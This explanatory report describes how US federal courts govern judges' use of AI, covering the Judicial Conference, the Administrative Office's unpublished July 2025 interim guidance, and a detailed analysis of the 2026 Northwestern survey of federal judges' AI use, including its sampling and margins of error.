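# AI guidance for US federal judges when the Northwestern survey appeared in April 2026

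## Who makes rules for federal judges

Federal judges in the United States and the lawyers who assist them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work, mostly to search for case law and review documents. Much of the debate concerns generative AI, software that produces new text or other content in answer to a request. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University survey, found that more than 60% of the 112 judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. When the survey appeared in April 2026, the federal courts had no permanent policy on such use. They had interim guidance sent to every federal court in July 2025, general ethics rules, and whatever individual courts and judges had decided for themselves. How far any of these binds a judge depends on who issued it. Authority over federal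 judges is divided among many bodies, several of which can do little more than advise.

### The judges and their chambers

Jaitley and colleagues counted 1,738 federal judges of four kinds in active service in August 2025. The 630 district judges preside over trials and decide most other questions in civil and criminal cases. The 177 appeals judges, also called circuit judges, review those decisions, usually in panels of three. Nearly all judges in both groups hold office for life. The 612 magistrate judges serve renewable terms in the district courts, where they handle early steps in criminal cases, pretrial disputes and, if the parties agree, whole civil cases. The 319 bankruptcy judges also serve fixed terms, in courts that are formally units of the district courts. Magistrate and bankruptcy judges make up more than half of the total, but they have no vote in the bodies that set policy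 for the judiciary.

A judge's office, called chambers, consists of a few law clerks, perhaps an assistant, and often some interns. Law clerks are lawyers, many of them recently out of law school and in the job for a year or two. They read the parties' filings, research the law, write memos for the judge, and often draft the orders and opinions that the judge revises and signs. Interns are usually law students who do smaller pieces of research. Staff may therefore use AI in a judge's work even if the judge never does, and some judges in the survey did not know whether their staff used it. In October 2025, two district judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that staff had used AI to draft court orders that contained factual errors. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) recounts that the drafts had skipped the chambers' usual review.

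### National and regional bodies

The Judicial Conference, chaired by the Chief Justice, is the national policymaking body of the federal courts. Its other 26 members are the chief judges of the 13 courts of appeals, one district judge from each of the 12 regional circuits (the areas into which Congress has grouped the courts) and the chief judge of the Court of International Trade. Wheeler (2003), in *A New Judge's Introduction to Federal Judicial Administration*, says most of the Conference's power comes from supervising the courts' central administration, which handles the budget, staff pay and statistics.

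A committee ordinarily considers a matter before the Judicial Conference does. The Chief Justice appoints the committees' members, who were mostly judges and numbered more than 200 when Wheeler wrote. This process is slow. When the head of the central administration asked whether to enable generative AI features in the judiciary's legal research products, one committee began coordinating with five others, and the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) had no decision to report at its March session.

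The federal courts' central administration is the Administrative Office (AO), which Congress created in 1939. It handles contracts, personnel systems and technology, advises courts, and supplies staff to the Judicial Conference's committees. The Chief Justice appoints its director, who answers to the Conference. In 2025 the director, Judge Robert Conrad, set up an AI Task Force of judges and court staff to recommend policy.

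The Federal Judicial Center, a separate agency, conducts research and trains judges and court employees but makes no rules. In February 2023, it published a guide that gives judges technical background on AI and points out legal issues AI may raise.

Each regional circuit also has a judicial council, made up of the circuit's chief judge and equal numbers of other circuit and district judges. According to U.S. Courts' *Governance & the Judicial Conference*, a council makes "all necessary and appropriate orders" for the administration of justice in its circuit, whereas the Conference's statutory role toward individual courts is to submit "suggestions" on management. Congress has directed judges and employees to carry out a council's orders.

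Below the councils, the 94 district courts handle much of their own administration. Seniority and age determine who becomes chief district judge, and no statute gives the chief judge general authority over the court's administration or over how the other judges work.

### The instruments, ranked by force

The table puts the instruments in order of formal authority, strongest first.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
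|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes and federal rules of procedure and evidence | Congress; for rules, the Supreme Court, subject to a veto by Congress | Judges, lawyers and parties | A higher court can reverse the judge; a judge can sanction a lawyer or party |
| Judicial Conference policy in the *Guide to Judiciary Policy* | The Conference, in some matters through a committee | Courts and their staff; judges in administrative matters | No general penalty; the Conference has leverage through money and staff posts, and a circuit council can issue an order |
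| Code of Conduct for United States Judges | The Conference | Federal judges below the Supreme Court | No automatic penalty; possibly a misconduct complaint |
| AO guidance | The AO | Nobody, strictly speaking | Nothing directly |
| A court's internal policy | The judges of that court | The court's staff; its judges largely by agreement | Discipline for staff; for judges, mainly pressure from colleagues |
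| A chambers policy | One judge | The people who work in that judge's chambers | The judge can dismiss them |

A new rule of procedure or evidence takes years to adopt. An advisory committee drafts it, the public comments, a standing committee and then the Conference approve it, and the Supreme Court decides whether to adopt it. Congress then has a period to block it. The one AI proposal far along in this process in spring 2026 was Evidence Rule 707, which would set standards for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The advisory committee had been studying AI evidence since 2023, and the proposal reached public comment in August 2025. It did not cover judges' own use of AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described the wider effort to write AI rules as stalled by objections, including disagreement over how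 to define AI, with officials moving toward shelving it.

Conference policy can be strict about equipment, money or staff positions. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2025) reported that its technology committee had approved language for the Guide requiring courts to follow a standard for managing IT assets. According to the same report, a bankruptcy judge may ordinarily have two chambers positions, and no judge may ordinarily have more than one senior-grade law clerk. When the chief bankruptcy judge in eastern Oklahoma took on work in a second district and wanted two senior clerks plus a third staff member, the Conference had to approve the exception. The Conference therefore controls how many clerks a judge may employ and at what grade, but it says much less about how they research cases.

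The Code of Conduct is a set of broad ethical canons, and the committee in charge of it advises on questions about it. In the six months before the March 2026 session, the committee issued 23 private opinions and gave 783 informal responses to questions. It also publishes opinions of general interest. The collection in U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2019) includes opinions on interns and on judges' use of social media.

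The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 sets out a separate process for discipline. Anyone may file a written complaint that a judge's behavior harms the proper and prompt running of the courts. The complaint goes to the chief judge of the circuit, who can refer it to the council. Wheeler notes that chief judges and councils dismiss the great majority of complaints because they are frivolous or are really objections to the judge's ruling. A party who thinks that AI led a judge to the wrong result would therefore probably do better to appeal.

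Guidance from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO) has less authority than a rule because its readers can choose whether to follow it. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AO (2025) described its interim guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions" that also contain recommendations. The guidance encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved AI tools, leaving that decision to each court. A court's internal policy on these tasks differs from its local rules, which it publishes for lawyers and parties and which the circuit council reviews for consistency with the national rules.

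For a law clerk, the practical importance of these instruments is roughly the reverse of their formal rank. The chambers policy ranks last, but the judge who wrote it sits in the next room and can fire the clerk. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that citing an invented case was "a terminable offense". Another, who had strict restrictions in place, wrote that anyone caught using AI would probably lose the job. But a chambers policy does not bind the judge who wrote it, who can change it at any time.

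### Why central orders are rare

The Conference has, in Wheeler's words, "no plenary authority to order action". In 1991 it indefinitely deferred a recommendation that Congress grant it such authority. Where no statute gives it direct power, it depends on judges' respect or agreement. Television cameras are the standard example. The Conference could cite an existing rule of procedure when it opposed cameras in criminal trials. For civil trials and appeals, it could only "strongly urge" the circuit councils in 1996 to keep cameras out of trial courtrooms and allow them in appellate courts. Almost all the councils did so, which suggests that urging can be effective.

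The reason for this restraint is judicial independence, the principle that a judge decides each case on the law and the facts without pressure from the government, the parties or other judges. Life tenure protects it, as does the practice of correcting wrong rulings through appeal rather than through a superior's instructions. Administrators can set rules for buying laptops without threatening that independence, but rules on which research tools a judge may consult, or how much of a draft a clerk may prepare with software, come much closer to controlling the reasoning in a case. The boundary between administration and judging is hard to define exactly, and administrators have mostly avoided issuing orders near it.

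Even the circuit councils, which can issue orders, do so sparingly and prefer to resolve matters informally. District judges have long viewed the councils with some suspicion. In a 1992 survey that Wheeler cites, 60% of district judges supported ending appellate courts' administrative supervision of district courts, compared with 14% of circuit judges.

Recent practice follows the same pattern. In 2025 the Conference's bankruptcy committee, concerned about how courts assigned certain large cases to judges, sent out guidance that courts should avoid reserving such cases for a selected panel. It then discussed the feedback and left the text unchanged. When the technology committee considered making people register their own phones and computers before connecting them to the judiciary's network, it noted the "sensitivity of this topic" and asked the AO for preliminary options. Given this caution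 over personal devices, a binding national order on how judges may use AI in their reasoning was never very likely. Central bodies have more control over contracts and networks, since they can decide which products the judiciary pays for and connects.

### Lawyers' filings are a separate matter

The rules on what lawyers file are much firmer, and they apply whether or not an AI tool wrote the text. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer, or a party without one, who signs a filing vouches that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. A judge can impose sanctions if that is untrue, and can also punish contempt and refer a lawyer to the state bar for discipline. Some judges have added standing orders on AI, which are published instructions to the lawyers and parties who appear before them.

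Rule 11 does not apply to judges' orders, because it covers only the papers that lawyers and parties present to the court. A judge who cites a case that does not exist is accountable mainly to a higher court, rather than to the presiding judge as a lawyer would be. The AO did not systematically track AI incidents even in court filings, and its director knew of them only "anecdotally".

### Chatbots and legal research tools

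Much of the argument over AI in chambers concerns the difference between two kinds of product. One is the general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which uses generative AI to answer questions on any subject. Its language model has learned patterns from an enormous body of text, and it composes an answer piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. Legal citations have a rigid form, with party names, a volume, a page and a year, so a model can easily produce one that looks right but refers to no real case. An invented case, quotation or fact that an AI system presents as real is called a hallucination. One judge in the survey described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

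Legal research AI, such as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research or Lexis+ AI, is generative AI inside a legal database. The system usually searches the database for relevant cases and statutes, then passes passages from them to a language model, which writes an answer citing them. The search step, called retrieval, makes wholly invented cases less likely, because the model is given text from real ones and the system can check citations against the database.

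AI tools that search real cases can still make other errors. Jaitley and colleagues give the example of a summary that misstates a case's holding, the point of law the court decided. The search may also miss the controlling case, or the model may mistake a losing party's argument for the court's own view. Such mistakes can be harder to catch than a fake case because the cited case exists. AI can also invent facts when it summarizes a real document. One judge had heard from a colleague who used AI to summarize the facts in a transcript, and the summary included a witness who had never testified. That story is second-hand and names no product, but it shows why a lawyer cannot assume a summary is accurate just because the AI worked from the actual record.

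The two sorts of product also overlap more than their labels suggest. Chatbots can search the web and cite what they find, and one clerk in the survey used Gemini for that reason, treating it "like an eager 1st year law grad". Jaitley and colleagues gave judges a list of named tools instead of defining AI. One respondent asked whether text prediction would count. Another, who had formally banned generative AI in chambers, added that the ban depended "on how you define that term".

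## What judges told the Northwestern survey

Judges who use AI are hard to count. Many courts let each judge decide whether to use it, and Wu (2026) notes in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that not all use becomes public. For NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, a project involving the National Center for State Courts, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges for an hour each in October and November 2025, which provided detail but no totals. The Northwestern team drew its judges at random to estimate how common AI use was among all federal judges. Daniel Linna, who led the study with the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, said in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, it was the first random-sample study of the subject.

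### The sample

No definitive list of federal judges exists, so Jaitley and colleagues built one from a legal almanac, the Federal Judicial Center's directory and the website Ballotpedia. They left out the Supreme Court, the Court of International Trade and judges on senior status, who have partly retired but may still hear cases. From the remaining 1,738 judges they drew a stratified random sample of 502, taking about 29% of each type of judge.

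The team announced the five-minute survey by email on December 1, 2025, sent it the next day, and closed it on December 19 after three reminders. It received 112 responses, a response rate of 22.3%. Four of these were emails from judges who said only that they did not use AI in their work. The survey was published on March 30, 2026, according to *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026), a notice from Paul, Weiss, a law firm whose associate co-led the work. The paper is dated April 2026.

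| Type of judge | Sampled | Responded | Response rate | Used AI daily or weekly | Never used a listed tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | 10 | 11 |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | 7 | 12 |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | 6 | 20 |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | 2 | 0 |
| All | 502 | 112 | 22.3% | 25 | 43 |

With only six appeals judges, the survey says almost nothing about the courts of appeals, and Jaitley and colleagues advise readers to treat those answers as anecdotal. (Their discussion of limitations also swaps the response rates of magistrate and district judges. The rates above match the counts.)

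### How often judges used AI

The first question covered how often judges used each of 12 named products at work. The researchers classified each judge by how often they used their most-used product. Of the judges, 22.4% used AI daily or weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely, while 38.4% had never used any of the listed products. Six judges (5.4%) used AI daily. Judges used legal research AI more commonly than general-purpose chatbots.

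The widely quoted figure of more than 60% includes everyone except the 43 judges who answered "never", so it counts 22 who said they rarely used AI. Of the 112 judges, 47 (42%) said they used it at least monthly.

Judges who used AI at home were more likely to use it at work. Jaitley and colleagues measured the link with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect association), and got 0.355, which they call moderate. They report that if the two habits were unrelated, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance would be about four in a million. That figure may be imprecise because the test spread 108 judges over 25 combinations of answers, about four per combination. One in five judges never used AI in either setting.

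Of 108 judges asked about AI's potential for the judiciary, 47 were optimistic, 45 were concerned and 16 were neutral. Optimists mostly hoped AI would save time, for example by summarizing trial transcripts. Many of the concerned judges feared that AI would invent cases, and one wrote that they would give "serious consideration to resigning" if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. Others worried that young lawyers would lose the ability to research and write. Several judges, including some optimists, expected more work from people without lawyers, who can now use AI to produce long filings that look sophisticated but have no legal merit.

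### What judges used it for

A second question listed tasks and let judges select all that applied. Of the 110 who answered, 28 chose one task and 26 chose two or more. The table gives the main results. The shares for summaries and timelines come from LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

| Task | Share of judges | Judges out of 110 |
|---|---|---|
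| Conduct legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Review documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Draft documents not filed in cases | 7.3% | 8 |
| Summarize text or audio | 7.3% | 8 |
| Prepare case timelines | 5.5% | 6 |
| Edit documents not filed in cases | 4.5% | 5 |
| Inform decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Edit filed documents | 2.7% | 3 |
| Draft filed documents | 1.8% | 2 |
| Make decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
| Other | 13.6% | 15 |
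| "I don't use AI in my work" | 50.9% | 56 |

These percentages cover all judges who answered, including those who did not use AI. Law360 reported the 30% for legal research as a share of the judges who use AI, but among the 54 judges who named any task, the share was 61%.

Eight judges had used AI to draft letters, emails or articles, and two had used it for filed documents such as orders and opinions. Much of the "other" category also had little to do with deciding cases. Judges mentioned speeches and slides, and one had asked Copilot for historical sources on a small country before attending a talk by a jurist from there. One judge used ChatGPT only to understand the technology.

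The survey did not define "make decisions". The two judges who chose that option might have meant rulings or something as minor as scheduling, and none of the published comments explains their answers. If one of them had misread the question, the true figure would be half as large.

Jaitley and colleagues also sorted the tasks into broader groups, and their "decision making" group came to 10.9%, or 12 judges. The group covers making decisions, informing them, and preparing questions for a hearing, trial or conference, so 10.9% is not the share of judges who let AI decide anything. At most seven judges said that AI made or informed decisions, so at least five of the 12 are in the group only because AI helped them prepare questions. One argument for the grouping is that choosing what to ask a lawyer is part of thinking through a case.

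### Why 51% said they did not use AI

The survey's two questions produced different counts of judges who don't use AI. On the list of products, 43 judges (38.4%) chose "never" for every product. On the list of tasks, 56 judges (50.9%) said they did not use AI in their work.

Fifteen judges account for the difference. They reported using at least one product at work, but then answered the task question by saying they did not use AI. Seven had described their use as rare, five as monthly and three as weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot, or used AI so little that they did not think of themselves as users. That is plausible for the seven rare users but less so for the three weekly ones. Some judges may instead have recognized "Westlaw AI-Assisted" on the list of products but not thought of it as AI when the next question used only the general term.

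Because of this inconsistency, whether a majority of judges had used AI in their work depends on which question is counted. Their answers to the product question put the share at 62%, while their answers to the task question put it at 49%. The product question probably gives the better estimate because it named products judges would recognize, but it may also have picked up uses they considered too slight to count.

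### Clerks and other staff

Judges also reported how other people in their chambers used AI. Of the 108 who answered, 39.8% said others used it for legal research, 16.7% said others used it to review documents, and 45% said nobody else used it. Judges reported somewhat more use by others than by themselves for every task except preparing questions for a proceeding and making decisions. LawNext's summary incorrectly reverses this comparison.

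These figures depend on what judges knew about AI use in their chambers. Jaitley and colleagues think a judge is more likely to miss a clerk's use of AI than to imagine it, so the true numbers are probably higher. Judges also had to answer the question, and the options did not include "I don't know". An unsure judge could choose "other" and explain, as some did, or guess that nobody used AI. The 45% may therefore include chambers where the judge had never asked.

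### The margin of error

Even a random sample differs from the population by chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* respondents is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If researchers drew many such samples, the true share would be within the margin about 95 times in 100. For an answer given by half of 112 judges, the margin is 9.3 percentage points. Because 112 is a noticeable fraction of 1,738, a standard correction reduces this to 9.0, the figure Jaitley and colleagues report.

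The same calculation gives a range of about 53% to 70% for the share of judges who had used a listed product, which was 61.6% in the survey. The whole range is above half, so sampling error alone does not undermine the finding that a majority had used one.

The formula works badly for very small counts. For the two judges out of 110 who drafted filed documents with AI, it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a method better suited to rare answers, gives 0.5% to 6.4%. Across 1,738 judges, that would be about 9 to 111 who draft filed documents with AI. The same range applies to the two who said that AI made decisions. For the three who edited filed documents, the range is 0.9% to 7.7%, so the survey does not show that editing is more common than drafting. The 30% figure for legal research is also uncertain, with a range of 22% to 39%.

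Comparisons between types of judge are weaker still, with margins of error of 14 to 17 points for bankruptcy, magistrate and district judges and 39 points for appeals judges. Ten of 31 bankruptcy judges used AI at least weekly, compared with six of 43 district judges. This 18-point gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Bankruptcy judges also responded at a higher rate than other judges, making up 28% of respondents but 18% of the population. Weighting each type of judge by its share of the population would raise the share who had used AI only slightly, from 62% to about 63%. That estimate depends heavily on the six appeals judges who responded, all of whom had used a listed product. Without them, it is about 59%.

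### Who stayed silent, and who was candid

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which judges were sampled. A larger source of doubt is that the 390 sampled judges who never replied may differ from the 112 who did. For a majority of all 502 to have used AI, about 47% of those 390 would also have to have used it. That is lower than the rate among respondents, but the actual rate among the 390 is unknown. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer a survey about it, but judges who used it may also have preferred not to say so.

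The judges had some reason to be reticent. They received the survey less than two months after Judges Wingate and Neals acknowledged that AI had introduced errors into their orders, and one respondent cited those incidents as a reason not to explore AI further. The researchers promised confidentiality and gave the judge on their team only totals and answers without identifying details. But the form was not anonymous, because respondents had to enter an email address.

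Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, is a known problem in surveys about AI. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Alex Kale, Yier Ling and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. Students reported far less use for themselves than for their peers. The public broadcaster KQED put the gap at 30 points and noted that students might be hiding their own use, overestimating that of their peers, or both. The federal judges' answers show a similar but much smaller gap, which could exist without any bias because clerks do much of the research in chambers and so have more occasion to use research tools. Jaitley and colleagues also point out that some judges might overstate their use to appear modern.

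The researchers chose not to define AI, which adds error in both directions. Judges who did not count an AI feature inside a familiar database would have underreported their use of AI. Others counted things the researchers may not have had in mind, such as a program that checks citations or the Gemini answer that "pops up" above Google search results.

### The judge among the authors

Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas, one of the survey's five authors, is a prominent advocate of careful AI use by judges. According to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), he helped found the Judicial AI Consortium, which educates judges about the technology. He also wrote a set of guidelines with four other judges and a professor, Maura Grossman, who belonged to the New York City Bar subcommittee that contributed to the survey. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard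 and colleagues, 2025) lists tasks for which judges may use AI, including legal research, timelines and summaries of filings, provided that a person verifies the results.

Rodriguez uses AI far more extensively than most respondents. He told Wu that he uploads the parties' filings to get a timeline of the case and asks AI for questions to put to a lawyer. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the outcome. Only two of 110 judges reported using AI to draft filed documents.

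None of this gives much reason to distrust the counts. The survey's introduction named the two Northwestern professors and the bar association but not Rodriguez, so his involvement probably didn't sway many answers. His views could have had more influence on the choice of questions and on the paper's conclusion that judges have an "unmet demand" for training.

### What the survey did not ask

The survey had questions on training and chambers policies but none on whether judges checked AI output or told the parties about it. Its questions about products were separate from those about tasks, so the published results do not show whether the two judges who used AI to draft filed documents did so with legal research AI or a general-purpose chatbot.

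The survey also had no questions about the interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO) had sent out four months earlier, so the results don't show how many judges had read it or changed anything because of it. One respondent mentioned the AI Task Force. Another, who banned generative AI in chambers, was still waiting for "clear directions from the AO". That judge may have missed the guidance, or may have read it and found it unclear.

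## The interim guidance of July 2025

The interim guidance was the closest thing the federal courts had to a national policy on their own use of AI, but it is not public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a four-page letter that Judge Robert Conrad, the AO's director, sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in October 2025.

### From notices to a task force

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts began alerting courts to the risks of AI in 2024. According to Conrad's letter, its early notices described in broad terms how AI tools could affect sensitive information, judicial opinions and procurement. The office also sent out background material on AI in filings by lawyers and parties, and pointed judges and staff to resources from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards.

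Conrad set up the AI Task Force in early 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) reported that April that the Task Force was examining whether the courts needed new policies, and that judges, clerks and other staff were already trying AI on routine administrative tasks. Its members are judges, senior court managers, technology staff and chambers staff from every type of federal court. Sidney Thomas, a federal appeals judge, leads the group. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Reuters story, says it has 24 members. The program of the Eighth Circuit's 2025 conference listed a report on the Task Force by C.J. Williams, a chief district judge from Iowa.

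Conrad asked the Task Force to identify the issues that AI raises for the courts and to recommend new or updated policies. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Annual Report 2025*, those recommendations go to the Judicial Conference. The Task Force therefore cannot make binding policy itself. It could produce interim guidance in the meantime, and the judiciary sent that guidance to all federal judges, chambers staff and other court personnel on July 31, 2025.

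MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the judiciary released the guidance after two judges issued error-ridden orders that staff had drafted with AI. The errors led to the disclosure of the Task Force's work but can't have started it. The orders dated from the summer of 2025, when the Task Force had existed for months, and the judges did not publicly acknowledge the role of AI until October.

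### How the public learned of it

Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to the two judges on October 6, 2025. Conrad forwarded their answers on October 21 with his own letter about the judiciary's wider efforts, and sent the same letter to Senator Richard Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat. The letter became public two days later, 12 weeks after the guidance went to the courts.

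A judiciary spokesperson declined to give FedScoop a copy of the interim guidance. FedScoop's article, *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, gives no reason for the refusal. The guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, according to InternetUA.

### What the letter reveals about the text

Conrad wrote that the guidance covers the use, procurement and security of AI tools, with recommendations on oversight, accountability, confidentiality, data security and education, "among other areas". He also summarized some of the advice. Users should not delegate core judicial functions to AI, and should take "extreme caution" when using it on novel legal questions. They should check everything AI produces, and both they and the people who approve the use of AI are accountable for the resulting work. They should consider whether to disclose that they used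 it, and to whom. Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

Conrad, who headed the agency that set up the Task Force, wrote this summary for senators who were asking about mistakes. What he included is probably accurate, but he had reason to emphasize the safeguards. He named procurement and data security as subjects but described no recommendations on either. A clerk could not learn from the letter whether it was acceptable to paste a sealed document into ChatGPT.

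The exact wording is also missing, and a judge deciding how far to use AI would want it. Conrad says the guidance "cautions against" delegating core functions. MeriTalk changed this to the weaker claim that the guidance "does not recommend" using AI to decide cases. InternetUA's version is stronger, saying that judges should not delegate those functions and must verify AI content. Some of that difference may come from translation.

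Definitions are another gap. Conrad gave two examples of core judicial functions, decision-making and adjudicating cases, and the full text may have more. Nor did he explain what counts as AI. A different set of guidelines for judges, in Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and treats generative AI as one part of it. If the interim guidance used a definition that broad, its advice to verify all AI output could extend to the ranking of results in an ordinary database search. If it covered only generative AI, it would not. (Those guidelines offer "general, non-technical advice", and Conrad used nearly the same phrase for the interim guidance. The Task Force may have borrowed from them, but the phrase is also common enough to be a coincidence.)

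The letter also leaves out any exceptions or worked examples the guidance may contain. The guidance may, for instance, treat a summary of a public brief differently from a draft opinion. Without its text, nobody outside the courts can tell whether a particular use judges reported in the Northwestern survey went against the guidance.

### What happens to a judge who ignores it

Judges could disregard all of the interim guidance without breaking any rule. Conrad called its contents suggestions and recommendations, and described the whole as "temporary guideposts". He mentioned no penalty, no deadline, and no duty to report whether a court had followed it. Some of the advice would be hard to violate. For example, the guidance recommends that judges consider whether to disclose AI use, so a judge who considers it briefly and decides against disclosure has followed the recommendation.

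Other parts of the guidance overlap with duties that judges already have. The guidance could still matter indirectly, because a chief judge weighing a misconduct complaint might treat it as evidence of what a careful judge would have done. The person complaining, however, could quote only Conrad's summary of it.

Conrad's letter lists what a judge can do about misconduct in lawyers' filings, but it gives no such list for judges who misuse AI, even though two judges' errors prompted the correspondence.

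The guidance can become binding on staff if their judge or court adopts it. A judge who tells a new clerk to follow it makes it a chambers policy, and a court can write parts of it into its rules for employees. Its force therefore depends on what each court and judge did after receiving it.

### Advice or orders

The main argument for giving judges advice rather than orders is judicial independence, which is also why central orders to judges are rare. Conrad wrote that the guidance was meant to permit "use of and experimentation with AI tools" while protecting the integrity and independence of the courts.

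There was also a case for experimentation, because nobody knew in 2025 which uses of AI would prove worthwhile. Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who led the judiciary's AI pilot work, told FedScoop in May 2025 that the courts' decentralized structure was a strength because one court could test something and others could then choose to copy it. This works only if courts know what the others are doing. The Task Force was considering a website where courts could share their uses of AI and their local policies, but in October 2025 Conrad said only that it "may recommend" developing one.

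A year later, Thomas said that people without lawyers had filed 49% of the Ninth Circuit's appeals the previous year, often in handwriting, and that the court had used AI to turn such documents into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits were also using AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against their filing requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, explained that the software flags a defect, without rejecting the appeal, so that the clerk's office can ask the person to correct the document and refile it.

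These are useful local experiments, but they come from court administration. Staff can compare a transcription with the handwritten page, and a person can refile a document that the software has flagged. AI's effect on a judge's reasoning is harder to spot, and harder to undo after a ruling, so success in the clerk's office only weakly supports letting chambers experiment as they like.

The case against relying on advice is that practice stays uneven. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas district judge who helped write the Northwestern survey, has repeatedly complained about this. "There are no standards right now," he said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, adding that the 94 federal districts had "basically 94 independent IT departments". The article is undated, so he may have been speaking before the guidance went out. But in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training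 Lags* (2026), published in June, he still described each district as responsible for its own AI policy. Rodriguez uses AI heavily himself, and he seems to want judges to have more help in using it properly, rather than less freedom to try it.

The survey lends him some support. Thomsen reported in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1% of judges said they had not been offered AI training or did not know whether it was available. Of those who were offered it, 73.8% attended. Nearly a quarter of the judges said they had no official policy on AI use. The judges answered in December 2025, four months after the courts received recommendations on AI education. These results suggest that sending out advice had not been enough to reach every chambers, but they don't prove that an order would have worked better, since courts may have needed more than four months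 to arrange courses and write policies.

Judges also need safe tools to experiment with. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argues that judges' AI options are unsatisfactory and proposes a secure testing environment, controlled by the judiciary, where they could try the most advanced models. This would give judges practical help without dictating how they decide cases. By the time the guidance became public, many executive agencies had partly done this by providing approved or customized tools on their own networks.

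The argument for advice over orders was reasonable in mid-2025, when the technology was changing quickly and the courts had little experience with it. Keeping the advice private is harder to defend, because publishing it would have shown lawyers and parties what the judiciary considered good practice without binding any judge. Security is the most obvious reason for withholding it, but Conrad called the contents general and non-technical, and the AO could have removed any sensitive passages.

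### The permanent policy

The Judicial Conference of the United States met on September 16, 2025, less than seven weeks after the guidance went out, and adopted no policy on judges' use of AI. AI came up there mainly in connection with the rules of evidence. This may be partly because committees prepare the Conference's business at meetings held well in advance. The committee on magistrate judges, for example, had met in June.

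That explanation does not apply to the next session, on March 10, 2026, which followed another round of committee meetings in the winter. The Judicial Conference of the United States again adopted no AI policy. Its technology committee had received an update on AI, and its budget committee had discussed the still unresolved question of the long-term cost of AI features in legal research contracts. Another committee had heard how court-appointed defense lawyers were using AI for research. In February, the Conference's Executive Committee had also chosen which parts of the judiciary's strategic plan to prioritize over the next two years. The priorities included standards of conduct, cybersecurity and modern computer systems, but none mentioned AI by name.

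AI had a higher profile by September 2026, when Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* listed misuse of AI among the hottest topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders. After that month's Conference session, Thomas said the Task Force had identified more than 60 issues and produced 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA. The July 2025 guidance was one of the 30. The issues ranged from information security and ethics training to probation, public defenders and cost control, so judges' own use of AI was only part of the group's work. That breadth may be one reason permanent rules were taking so long.

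Thomas expected the Task Force to present more recommendations over the following year, after which the matter would go on the Conference's agenda. By early December 2026, no permanent policy had appeared. The stalled rulemaking that Law360 described in November is separate, and its failure would not prevent the Conference from adopting a policy for judges and their staff.

The Conference normally meets in March and September, and the earliest regular session at which it could act is March 2027. Thomas's timetable suggests September 2027 or later. The Executive Committee can act for the Conference between sessions, as it did in 2025 to let an Oklahoma bankruptcy judge serve in a second district. The AO could also revise the interim guidance at any time, and if it handled a new version as it did the first, the public might not hear about it for months.

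## Policies of individual courts and chambers

The interim guidance left courts to decide which AI products to approve and what staff may do with each. According to the letter that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO) sent to the Senate, the guidance encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which people may use "locally approved AI tools". A court that does so might approve the AI in Westlaw for finding cases but not for writing orders, or approve Copilot for emails but not for work with case files.

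The letter doesn't specify which products or tasks a court should approve, or who should approve them, which could be the court's judges voting together, its technology staff, or each judge alone. Individual courts generally have considerable autonomy, FedScoop noted. If a court makes no list of what it approves, each judge decides individually. A chief judge has no general authority over how the others work, so two judges in the same courthouse can have opposite rules.

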